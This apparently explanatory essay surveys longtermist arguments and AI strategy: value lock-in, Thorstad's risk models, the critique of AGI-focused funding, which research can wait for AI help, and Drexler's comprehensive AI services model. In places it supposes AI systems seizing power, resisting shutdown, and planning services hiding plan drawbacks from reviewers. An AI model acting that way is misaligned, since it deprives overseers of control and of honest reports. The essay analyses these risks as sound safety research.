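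All of this assumes that people learn to give AI systems the values they intend. If they don't, and keep building more powerful systems anyway, Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result is permanent rule by misaligned AI. They claim that lock-in is feasible but leave open whether people would choose it. A commenter argued that if all the systems shared a flaw in their reasoning, a persuasive but mistaken argument could lead the whole civilisation away from its original values, and that voting wouldn't help because every voter would make the same mistake. A respondent agreed that a civilisation that keeps thinking about its values can't be sure where it will end up, but said it could still remove other causes of change.

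In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes ways values could last with less planning. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Religious or political extremists might alter their brains so they could never lose their convictions. Inventions have upset many regimes, but they would also stop once people had discovered every important technology.

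MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" matters most for timing. Suppose a world government can secure its power for ten years. It uses that time to make another 20 years in power very likely, then uses those 20 to secure 40 more. It never needs a plan that would work forever. The point of no return could therefore arrive well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, and MacAskill thinks a group may already be able to start on this path.

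A modest version of this may be happening at AI companies, which write specifications of how their models should behave. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, published by Forethought, James Tillman warns that rules intended for today's models could end up governing much more capable ones. Training data, company procedures, users' habits and public expectations make such rules harder to change. Someone who improves a rule now can reasonably expect to affect the next few generations of models, though an effect lasting centuries would require many further steps.

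It is possible to know that an effect will last without knowing whether it will be good. The forum critique gives the example of promoting democracy in a way that enables immediate space colonisation, which could lose a great deal of value. MacAskill himself says in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that nobody has vetted his proposals deeply. He also thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so he would aim for what he calls *viatopia*, a state with very little existential risk, in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. This is an easier target, because it is much easier to predict that a permanent dictatorship would be bad than to know the best way to divide up the galaxy.

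The reply therefore works for fairly few actions, mostly ones that prevent or shape a possible lock-in. Thorstad (2021) suggests more generally in *The scope of longtermism* that longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than many of its supporters think.

### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill used to doubt that people today live at an unusually influential time. There may be millions of centuries to come, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if this one were among the most important, and later generations should know more about how to help. Both points are reasons to save money for later use. A dollar growing at 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, according to a Global Priorities Institute summary of his essay *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*

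By 2025 he believed the world was entering one of the most critical periods in human history. An intelligence explosion could bring most of the technologies for lock-in within years or decades, and he thought AGI would probably arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today. He now expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover.

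On his estimate, a third of the uncertainty would be resolved by 2100. That would make this century extraordinary, because if influence were equal across a million centuries, only about a millionth would be resolved in each. Later generations would still have plenty to decide, since two thirds of the uncertainty would remain.

The change also affects when a longtermist should spend. A fund left to grow for 200 years cannot influence decisions people make in the next twenty. In 2021 Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley had already suggested that a fund for the far future should pay out when a good opportunity arose, such as in the period before advanced AI becomes widespread. Someone who cares only about the next million years may therefore have good reason to spend everything just before takeoff.

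### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but questions how much future there is to save. In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of human extinction, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That equals the value of four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

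Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a tenth and leave later risks unchanged. If the risk is 20% per century, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival. Surviving is worth five centuries in expectation, counting this century and the equally risky ones after it, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century's value. If the risk is only 2%, the cut adds 0.2 points, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth. When risk is higher, the same proportional cut adds more to the chance of survival, but the future is worth less, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century's value.

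Longtermists might reply that later centuries will be more valuable because more people will live in them, and live better. Thorstad models this too. If value grows linearly, so that the hundredth century is a hundred times as valuable as the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of this century's value when the risk is 20% per century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times this century's value. Neither figure is close to astronomical. With squared growth and a risk of only 0.2% per century, however, the cut is worth 49,950 times this century's value, so its worth depends heavily on later centuries being safe.

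In the same model, persistent risk weakens the case for any long-run work, including work to improve the quality of the future (*F*). If every future century carries a 20% risk, making all of them 1% better is worth only 4% of one century's value.

The case becomes stronger again if the present is a "time of perils", a dangerous period that gives way to lasting safety. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk stays at 20% per century for a while and then drops. The results below are in units of one century's value.

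| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Work today can have enormous value only if existential risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Space settlement would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a small share of the total. Ord, whose estimates Thorstad uses, puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six and all natural risk at one in ten thousand. Greater wisdom might help, but nobody has explained how it would reduce the risk that much.

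Thorstad thinks the best argument comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose model shows that richer societies should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the largest risks come from technology. He also argues that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also be used to deflect one towards it.

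In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity that can manage every risk. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be such an entity. If lock-in is feasible, longtermists therefore have an answer to Thorstad, but the concentration of power that could make the future safe could also preserve bad values for just as long. If nothing can bring about lasting safety, both survival and lasting improvement are worth much less than longtermists suppose.

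### The cost to people alive now

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the social effects of automated systems, has a different objection. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that debates about AGI and the far future draw attention and money away from harms that AI causes now, such as algorithmic discrimination, the working conditions of people who train AI and the effects of data centres on local communities. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to AGI being the sole focus.

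Part of their complaint is that people treat the arrival of AGI as inevitable, so policy becomes about adapting to superintelligence and citizens never get to ask whether they want it. They also object to multiplying estimates of AI risk by trillions of future lives, because the estimates are personal judgements not based on repeated trials, yet the result outweighs any violation of a living person's rights. And they think companies find a focus on distant catastrophe convenient, because a firm can fund research on it without threatening its current business.

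The point about inevitability still holds even though AI has advanced quickly since 2025. Fast progress makes AGI more likely, but governments can still restrict what companies build, and people who plan only for AGI's arrival may overlook that option. The evidence that long-term work crowds out other work is weaker. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and describe how people connected to effective altruism gained influence in the US Senate. This shows that one side has a lot of money and access, but to show crowding out, they would also need evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms, or that work on those harms shrank as a result.

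Their criticism of the arithmetic is stronger, and academic philosophers make a related one. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism conflicts with a range of moral theories that limit how far small benefits to many people can together outweigh a large benefit to one. On such a view, slightly improving the prospects of each of a trillion future people might not justify letting someone die today, however large the total benefit. Greaves and MacAskill had hoped their conclusion would hold under any plausible moral theory, and Heikkinen's argument suggests that it doesn't.

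The two sides agree on some projects. Loi and colleagues warn that human rights violations can weaken democracies until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. MacAskill wants to prevent small groups from using AI to concentrate power. Both could support independent oversight of how governments use AI in policing. The two sides would disagree about a grant to investigate a welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. Loi and colleagues would fund it because those people have a right to fair treatment, while a strong longtermist would first ask whether the investigation would make a lasting difference.

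## Which problems can be left until AI can help, and which cannot?

Someone who cares mainly about the long run still has to choose which questions to work on this year. In early 2026, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author argued in *Which questions can't we punt* that many of the highest-stakes questions in AI strategy research can wait. This field studies how the arrival of advanced AI will go and what people should do about it.

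### The just-in-time strategy

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend a *just-in-time strategy* of working first on questions that people must answer before AI can help much with them. There are already more open questions than researchers have time for. At some point AI will hugely increase the capacity for this kind of research, and more people will probably take an interest in it. Human work done before then on a question that could have waited may add very little.

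Suppose people work on a question for ten years before AI can help, and AI then adds the equivalent of a thousand years of work. An eleventh year of early work would raise the total from 1,010 years to 1,011, or about 0.1%. If people had to settle the question before AI could help, the same extra year would raise the total from 10 to 11, or 10%. If equal percentage increases do equal good, a question that can wait has to be about a hundred times more important than one that can't for the extra year to do as much good. This disadvantage doesn't apply to early work that makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better.

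The essay's early period ends soon after capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. The guess is five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15, so the period could be over by mid-2027 or last until 2041. The last part of the increase could be quick. If AI's contribution to strategy research caught up with people's and then grew 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI research effort as a whole, total capacity would reach 100 times the human level about 17 months later.

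How much happens in the early period depends on the order in which AI gains its abilities. People could have excellent advice before much else has changed if AI becomes good at strategy research early, but they may have to deal with enormous changes largely unaided if that ability comes late. The essay generally assumes that small transformations come before the corresponding large ones. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), which some of the same people wrote, adds that the world may already be very different by the time the biggest challenges arrive. A plan for superintelligence that assumes today's companies, governments and economy could therefore be out of date before anyone needs it.

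The essay's priorities are five groups of questions. The first is about how the early period will unfold, including which abilities AI will gain first, whether a few companies will dominate the industry and which institutions will keep working. The second is about early dangers. AI systems might seek power before they are superintelligent, and people might use them to concentrate power. Some of society's checks and balances may also stop working as AI takes over more jobs, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors think people have to predict which ones will fail and repair them beforehand. They also worry that early AI systems could overwhelm researchers with convincing but worthless work.

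A third cluster concerns what would leave the world in a good position when the early period ends, such as how widely people share power. Here they would look ahead only to about the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold, because they doubt anyone can reason reliably about what comes later. The fourth concerns what people can change in the meantime. Influencing the order in which AI applications arrive may be one of the biggest opportunities, although some useful applications carry risks. For example, tools that help countries reach agreements could also help criminals collude.

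The last cluster is about basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is and when a group of systems counts as a single agent. AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones, in which case human work on concepts would stay useful for longer. Some of this work also involves steps that must be done in order, so it may need to start early even if the answers matter only much later. A commenter on the essay doubted that such work deserves priority, because it is the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

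Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would keep the general questions about later periods and drop the specific ones. They don't abandon any subject completely, but they want researchers to assume that a question about a late stage can wait unless there is a particular reason to think it can't.

| Subject | Leave until later | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legal system for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems, which could lead on to later rules |
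| AI safety | How governments should align or deploy superintelligence | Misalignment in earlier systems, and better concepts for thinking about alignment |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only much stronger AI would make possible | Nearer-term coups and concentration of power |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal | Whether systems that can make deals will arrive before people want to offer them |
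| AI welfare | How companies should respond to AI systems' reports about themselves | Which early decisions about AI welfare will be hard to reverse |

They recommend a small first effort even on the questions in the middle column, partly in case they are wrong about what can wait. They also accept that some worldviews justify working directly on superintelligence now. One commenter thought they would postpone too much work on AI welfare, since early research might stop bad norms from becoming established or set good ones with little effort.

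### What if the help doesn't arrive in time?

As Ord pointed out in a reply to the essay, the hundredfold penalty applies in full only if the later work is certain to happen. An intelligence explosion might happen inside a company that has no interest in the question. AI might improve more slowly at the kind of thinking the question needs, or people might need the answer earlier than they expected.

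In his simple example, there is a 50% chance that a topic later receives more than 100 times as much work as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it receives no appreciable extra work. If *p* is the chance of all that later work, and early work keeps a hundredth of its value when it happens, the expected value of early work is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/100

as a fraction of what it would be worth if nobody did any more. With *p* at 50% this is 0.505, so the value roughly halves. At 90% it is 0.109, or about a tenfold cut. Even at 99% the cut is only fiftyfold.

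A 50% chance that AI will make someone's work redundant halves the work's expected value, which is often too small a cut to change what they should do. A lawyer who has spent her career on space treaties might easily do more than twice as much good there as in near-term AI policy, in which case she should stay where she is. If the chance were 90%, staying would make sense only if she were about ten times as effective in her own field. Ord therefore treats the prospect of AI help as an important factor in choosing a topic, but he doesn't think it should rule topics out.

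He also worked out what this means for how the field should divide its effort. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, the value of extra work on a topic is inversely proportional to the work already done. The best division makes the last hour equally valuable on every topic, so each topic should receive work in proportion to its importance multiplied by the chance that no flood of AI work comes. If three topics are equally important and the chances of that flood are zero, 50% and 90%, the second should get half as much work as the first, and the third a tenth as much. A total of 160 researcher-years would be split into 100, 50 and 10. If the third topic were ten times as important as the first, it should get as much work as the first.

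That is considerably more than a small first attempt, especially for anyone who accepts large estimates of how much the long run matters. But the rule depends on assuming logarithmic returns, which suits problems of unknown difficulty. When COVID-19 appeared, spending a second million dollars would hardly have improved the chance of supplying a vaccine to billions of people, whereas spending a second hundred billion might have. If a late-stage topic also needs a large minimum effort, ten researcher-years could achieve nothing. Ord acknowledged that his all-or-nothing assumption about AI help might also affect the result.

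Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's arithmetic but thought it could hide the more important question. If early work on a topic matters only if AI help doesn't arrive in time, researchers should ask how much good a given effort would do in that case. Suppose timely help is 90% likely, but in the other 10% of cases a year of early work does five times as much good as Ord's calculation assumes. Early work then keeps about half its value. If it does only a fifth as much good, it keeps about 2%.

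Leverage in worlds without timely AI help could be high, because decision-makers would have little other research to use. It could also be low, because a world that fails to get good AI advice may be too badly run to use good human advice. Cotton-Barratt thought these worlds looked significantly worse, but he was unsure where people have more leverage. Ord agreed that this was the right way to frame the problem in principle. Someone already working on a late-stage topic can apply this framing fairly easily by writing for readers who will have no AI to consult, but it is harder to apply when choosing between topics.

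People can also make timely AI help more likely. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of handling a problem well with timely AI analysis and a 30% chance without it. Raising the chance of timely analysis by ten percentage points raises the chance of a good outcome by five points, even if nobody learns more about the problem. Both men thought such work could be important. One commenter wondered whether strategy researchers should do much less research themselves and concentrate on handing it over to AI well.

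They still disagreed about how confident one could be that AI would help. Ord thought it was hard to reach 90%. He added that outsiders might have no access to the best tools, and that new ideas might need years to spread before anyone acts on them. Cotton-Barratt thought that higher confidence was often reasonable, because things that are very hard now will become easy during a technological singularity, and people usually do useful things once they are easy enough. He compared this to predicting, before the industrial revolution, that humanity would gain far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

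The Moon comparison works well for dividing up galaxies, since nobody can do that until technology is far more advanced. It works less well for decisions that people can make at any time, such as signing a treaty or giving an AI system authority over an army. Some evidence also supports Ord's worry about uneven abilities. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI was much better at helping her friends who do machine-learning research than at helping with her own work, which included strategic thinking and decisions about grants. If that gap persists, AI could transform the world before it is much help to the people trying to plan for the change.

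### Does human research add to AI research or multiply it?

Both sides of that exchange treat human and AI research as interchangeable, so that a thousand years of AI work far outweighs ten years of human work. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts this additive model, in which solving alignment takes a certain amount of research whether people or AI systems do it, with a multiplicative one. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct AI systems and judge their work, as a professor supervises graduate students. The better the people understand the subject, the more useful research they get from the same amount of AI labour.

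The difference grows as AI does more. If *H* is the human contribution and *A* is the AI contribution, we can compare what happens when people double *H* from 1 to 2.

| AI contribution (*A*) | Total if they add (*H* + *A*) | Gain | Total if they multiply (*H* × *A*) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 → 12 | 9% | 10 → 20 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 → 1,002 | 0.1% | 1,000 → 2,000 | 100% |

As AI labour becomes plentiful, early human research loses nearly all its value if human and AI contributions add together, but keeps its full proportional effect if they multiply. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that what people learn today could be worth ten times as much in research output during crunch time. He also concludes that researchers should start on very ambitious ideas now, because the next generation of AI is less likely to make such ideas obsolete.

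Taken literally, the multiplicative model also implies that human understanding achieves nothing without AI help, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. In practice, a year of research usually produces both findings and people who understand the subject better. The findings matter most if AI help never comes, which is the case Ord wanted to insure against, while the understanding matters most if it does. Counting only the findings therefore undervalues early work on late-stage topics.

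One person who replied to the post doubted that human supervision would limit progress for long. He argued that a bigger obstacle will be that companies can't safely use their most powerful models, so researchers should work on *scalable oversight*. These are methods for checking AI systems' work when people can't easily check it all, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having AI systems debate each other. Better oversight would help with every problem, whereas studying one problem makes a researcher a better supervisor for that problem only.

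Gietelink Oldenziel objected that nobody can tell whether an oversight method keeps the risk of catastrophe constant as companies use stronger models, because there is no scientific way to estimate that risk. He noted that expert estimates of the overall chance of doom run from 0.0001% to 99%, and thought only basic scientific progress would fix this. The other side replied that experts should disagree much less about a particular model, used in a particular way, after extensive testing. A company could also ask its safety team whether two plans worry it equally. That may be good enough for choosing between plans, but it won't reveal a danger the team doesn't understand.

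Another commenter's everyday experience with language models gives the multiplicative model some support. He found them useful only for questions he could almost answer already, because he could then tell right answers from wrong ones. He suggested that they multiply competence, and that when competence is negative, more AI labour makes things worse. For example, people who know little about a subject may act on research that is convincing but worthless.

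The people who use the results also need some understanding. The ideas in Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* include scenario planning on demand. A reader with experience of scenario planning replied that the exercise is often worth more than the report it produces, because it brings the relevant people together and makes them think about the future. A minister who receives a hundred excellent AI-written scenarios may be no better prepared if she hasn't worked through any of them.

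This doesn't require a large team on every topic. If the aim is to have people who can recognise good work, a few who know a late-stage subject well may be enough. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* compared this to hiring, which is easier when the employer knows how to do the job.

### Opportunities that close before AI can help

The most extreme argument for waiting is that alignment is the only problem people need to solve before superintelligence arrives. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so other preparations wouldn't matter, and people could ask an aligned one to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this argument at length in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

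They agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, spending more on searching for drugs by hand will help only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that can shape people's preferences, because both will probably come late. But they still want at least a few people to develop expertise in case these technologies affect other problems.

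Other problems may arrive before anyone has a superintelligence to consult. For example, AI could damage society's ability to reason before it can help people regulate such effects competently. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the danger of a human seizing power with AI to come before the danger of AI seizing power alone, because a takeover would be easier for AI systems with help from people who already have some power. In some cases the best response is to delay the problem. A temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System would have to come early, but it would let people leave most of the thinking about settlement until they could consult superintelligent advisers.

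Decisions made now can also set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that countries were settling norms and laws on autonomous weapons that could affect how far they later build up drone armies. If governments agree on these rules in the next few years, anyone who waits until the 2030s for better AI advice will be too late to influence them.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country would prefer a guarantee of 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it. Both options give it 20% on average, but a fifth of everything after an intelligence explosion would be enormous, and most countries would not want to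 risk it for the chance of more.

Both sides might accept such a deal, but only before one of them has won. Suppose the leading country has an 80% chance of winning and its rival has 20%. Each values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. Racing is then worth 0.8 to the leader and 0.2 to the rival. A guaranteed 80/20 split is worth about 0.89 to the leader and 0.45 to the rival, so both do better by agreeing. Once the leader has won, however, keeping everything is worth 1 to it, so it has no selfish reason to accept 0.89.

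The opportunity would shrink gradually before it disappeared. In this example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would give up up to 36% of the world's resources for certainty, but a leader with a 99% chance would give up at most 2%. If a government values each additional bit of power as much as the last, it has nothing to gain from certainty at any stage. The winner could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it would be very hard to make such a commitment credible, although they think AI might help. Research on how to verify and enforce the deal would therefore have to start before the race is decided.

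The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions and more power to do it.

This partly conflicts with *Which questions can't we punt*, which proposes postponing long-lasting deals about the future. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a deal can settle the general principle and leave the details for later. For example, the United States and China could agree now that neither will use superintelligence to dominate the other, and use AI advice later to decide who gets which asteroids. The essay's priorities include early actions that will be hard to reverse, which supports working on the principle now.

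### Who will get AI advice, and when?

Early work can also improve the help AI gives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data about important problems, writing well-defined questions and building software that helps models work on them. Getting that help even a few months sooner could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, because AI systems might do an enormous amount of work in that time and the help could arrive before the problem does.

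Officials may be slow to use AI advice that everyone else already has. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Governments could change their procurement rules, agree confidentiality terms with AI companies and train staff before a crisis. Cotra also warned that regulators might be left with much slower tools than the companies they oversee.

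Access to good AI advice won't be enough if leaders ignore it. Politicians can already consult impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology, and they may choose AI advisers the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think building trust in good advice could take time. The rules companies write for their models could also determine whether an AI adviser helps a president pursue narrow self-interest or encourages him to question his plans.

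If only the heads of a few AI companies or a small group of officials can get this advice from superintelligence, everyone else will find it hard to hold them accountable. MacAskill and Moorhouse want access to be as wide as possible, except for dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons. Whether to leave problems to future AI therefore depends partly on who will control it. A citizen who expects to have no access has less reason to postpone work than a company that expects to own the best model.

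### Preparations that take years

Strategy research is unusually easy to postpone because it consists almost entirely of thinking. Much of the other preparation for advanced AI also requires building factories, passing laws or getting people used to an idea. Suppose a project needs one year of research and three years of construction. AI that makes only the research 100 times faster would reduce the total from four years to slightly over three. If all four years were research, the same AI would reduce them to about two weeks.

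Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people should think about what AI will be comparatively worst at when the danger arrives, and in many cases specialise in that now. Her main physical examples are protective equipment and vaccine stockpiles. She expects AI to learn fastest where it gets quick, clear feedback, such as whether computer code runs. A reader can judge a white paper on biodefence in an afternoon, so developers can train AI to write papers that readers like. Training AI to manage thousands of people and robots through a year-long plan is much harder, so AI might be able to design an excellent mask well before it can help make ten billion of them.

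Robots could shorten some of these delays. Cotra thinks robotics is progressing fairly quickly, and automated factories could produce protective equipment much faster than today's. But those factories would have to be running before the danger arrives, and stockpiles are partly a precaution in case they aren't.

Institutions also cause delays. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key American regulatory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. Forethought suggests that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Faster research would not have shortened that notice period, but people can write emergency exceptions into such rules years beforehand.

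Political terms usually last several years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends. They will also rely heavily on what they already know, because they may not be able to learn fast enough once events speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as a reason to start early on helping responsible people into these positions and teaching decision-makers the necessary background.

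Diplomacy may be even harder to speed up. AI could help find an agreement that suits both the United States and China, but Cotra expects that people from the two countries would still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, suggested planning some of those meetings in advance, though he admitted this sounded a bit crazy. Cotra gave the example of a treaty to slow AI down and use much of the available computing power on the problems AI creates. She thinks it takes years for an idea like that to become familiar enough for leaders to consider it in a crisis, or even to ask AI to work out the details.

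These delays determine how late people can start. If a pandemic defence takes three years to build and the danger arrives in 2031, construction has to begin by 2028. If the danger arrives in mid-2027, that project can no longer be finished in time, and only existing stockpiles and measures that take a few months can help.

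## Would AI services arrive before AI agents, and would that give more time to act?

How late people can start also depends on what kind of AI arrives first. Much early writing on AI risk imagined an *agent*, a system that makes plans and acts in the world to achieve goals. It would improve itself until it was far more intelligent than anyone, and people would have no comparable AI to help them deal with it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people will have, or could easily have, superhuman AI tools for almost every task before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. If he was right, there would be a period in which AI could help a great deal but could not yet take over.

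### How services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler called his model *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program, usually within limits on time and resources. His standard example is translation. Knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives improves translation, so a superhuman translation service might have more knowledge of the world than any person does. But it would only take in text in one language and return text in another. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another.

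The limits matter because they address the usual reason for fearing agents. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, has reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. A service that has two seconds to translate a page gains nothing from either. Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds that people expect intelligence to come with a drive to survive because every intelligence they have known came from evolution, and organisms that didn't preserve themselves left no descendants. AI developers select systems for how well they do their tasks, so Drexler thinks these systems need not have such a drive.

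He also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. In humans the two go together, but AI developers usually train a system and then release a fixed version of it. If self-driving cars each cover 10,000 miles a year, one car would need 10,000 years to gather 100 million miles of experience, but a fleet of 100,000 would need about five weeks. The manufacturer can combine the fleet's data, train better software, test it and send it to every car, so all the cars improve without any of them rewriting itself.

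AI research could speed up in a similar way. It consists of many fairly separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Drexler argued that if AI can eventually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too, one after another. By 2017, researchers were using machine learning to find neural network designs that outperformed those designed by people. Automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but the improvement would be spread across many tools and laboratories. Drexler thought it would be harder to get there with a self-improving agent, because its builders would have to combine all those research skills in one system and also make it autonomous.

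In his model, the word "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". A system is generally intelligent if it can gain new abilities when it needs them. A collection of services can do this if it includes services that build new ones. If a client asks for something no existing service can do, the development services design, test and release one that can.

By that definition, CAIS can do anything an AGI agent could do. That does not rule out dangerous agents, because a complete set of services would include building one, as Drexler acknowledged. The testable part of his model is the prediction that developers will reach each level of ability sooner and more easily with services than with one self-improving agent.

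CAIS still includes agents, as one kind of product among many. A self-driving car is an agent because it plans and acts to reach a destination, and Drexler expected people to want many systems like it. He saw no need for an agent with wide-ranging goals of its own. He also saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

### How services might design a drug

One well-known worry is that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that nobody has to give the whole job to one system. Suppose a charity wants a drug for a rare cancer. A modelling service reads the research and suggests proteins for the drug to block, and the charity's scientists choose three. Several design services compete to propose molecules, while other services look for flaws in them, such as likely liver damage. A planning service works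 out how to test the best 20 molecules within the budget, and a laboratory runs the experiments. If the results show the drug has trouble reaching the tumour, and no existing service can predict this, a development service uses the laboratory's data to build one that can.

People would keep control of spending, animal experiments and human trials, partly because the law requires it. AI could improve their oversight. One service might explain what a research plan would mean for patients, and another might predict which parts people would object to, so that reviewers could focus on those. Regulators, doctors and patients would make the final decisions.

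Every service in this example completes its task and stops. None has curing cancer as its own goal, so none has a reason to kidnap anyone. Coordination is the riskiest part, because a single service that assigned the tasks, moved the money and decided what to do next for several years would look much more like the agent people fear. In a 2026 essay, Drexler recommends dividing that job too, as large human organisations do. Competing systems propose plans, people choose between them with AI advice, and separate systems carry out pieces of the chosen plan, each with its own budget and limited authority. He notes that nobody who worked on the Moon landings understood the whole project, and no single agent controlled it.

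### What would change if services came first

People could use powerful services to prepare for powerful agents, so an agent would not be the only system with superhuman abilities. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), gives examples: superhuman monitoring systems might notice a rogue agent causing trouble, strategic planners might work out how to stop it, and military research systems might design the weapons to do so. Drexler thought the defenders could have far more computing power and information than the agent, as well as years to prepare.

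If superhuman research services arrive several years before any agent that could take over, a just-in-time strategy would leave much of the work on controlling superintelligent agents until those services can help. It would address misuse earlier, because people could misuse the services as soon as they arrive.

In his 2018 talk, Drexler said he worried most about instability over the next 10 to 20 years. An arms race between states might lead to war, political groups might use AI propaganda to swing elections, or someone might release a hacking system that wrecked the computers an economy depends on. He wanted people to pay more attention to human decision-makers with AI than to AI systems acting alone, partly because humans would understand the strategic situation sooner, including the possibility that intelligence agencies were watching. In his report he also warns about services that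 people enjoy but that harm them, such as games that AI has made more addictive.

Alexander describes a related concern of Paul Christiano's, that AI services may be much better at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than at vaguer ones, such as giving people something of real value. Companies that cared only about profit would then gain more from AI than people trying to live good lives.

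Power could become more concentrated too. Drexler thought AI research services could develop in one place or in many, but he recognised that accelerating progress might concentrate capabilities in a few hands. Whoever had the best service for creating new services would have an advantage in nearly every other field, from weapons to persuasion. This could end badly even if no AI system rebelled. The arrival of services before agents would therefore give more time to prepare for AI takeover, but would be less reassuring about the risk of people using AI to seize power.

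This order would also give researchers more to observe. Drexler expected simpler versions of advanced systems to come first and small failures to come before large ones, which would give safety researchers a lot of experience with AI that misbehaves without causing a catastrophe. That would reduce what Ord calls nearsightedness. For instance, someone working on deception could study planning services that hide the drawbacks of their plans from reviewers, instead of guessing what such a problem might look like.

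The model includes no estimate of how long this period would last, and the services would shorten it by speeding up AI research. If human researchers would need ten years to get from powerful services to dangerous agents, services that made their research five times as fast would cut that to two. Safety research that sped up equally would get as much done in those two years as it would have in ten, but a vaccine factory that takes three years to build would not be ready. Drexler warned that both ordinary dangers, such as misuse and economic disruption, and extreme ones could arrive sooner than people expected.

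Drexler's 2026 essay suggests one kind of preparation that suits a short period. Analysts can work out now how rival states might switch from an arms race to defence, and how each could check what the other was doing. Leaders wouldn't have to support the plan until a crisis made them want one. A few people could do this work cheaply, and it would be useful even if agents arrived early.

### What could end the services-only period?

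Drexler thought people would probably end this period by building AGI agents unless someone actively prevented it, because many people want to build them and advanced services would make it easier. Most of his critics think this would happen sooner than he expected.

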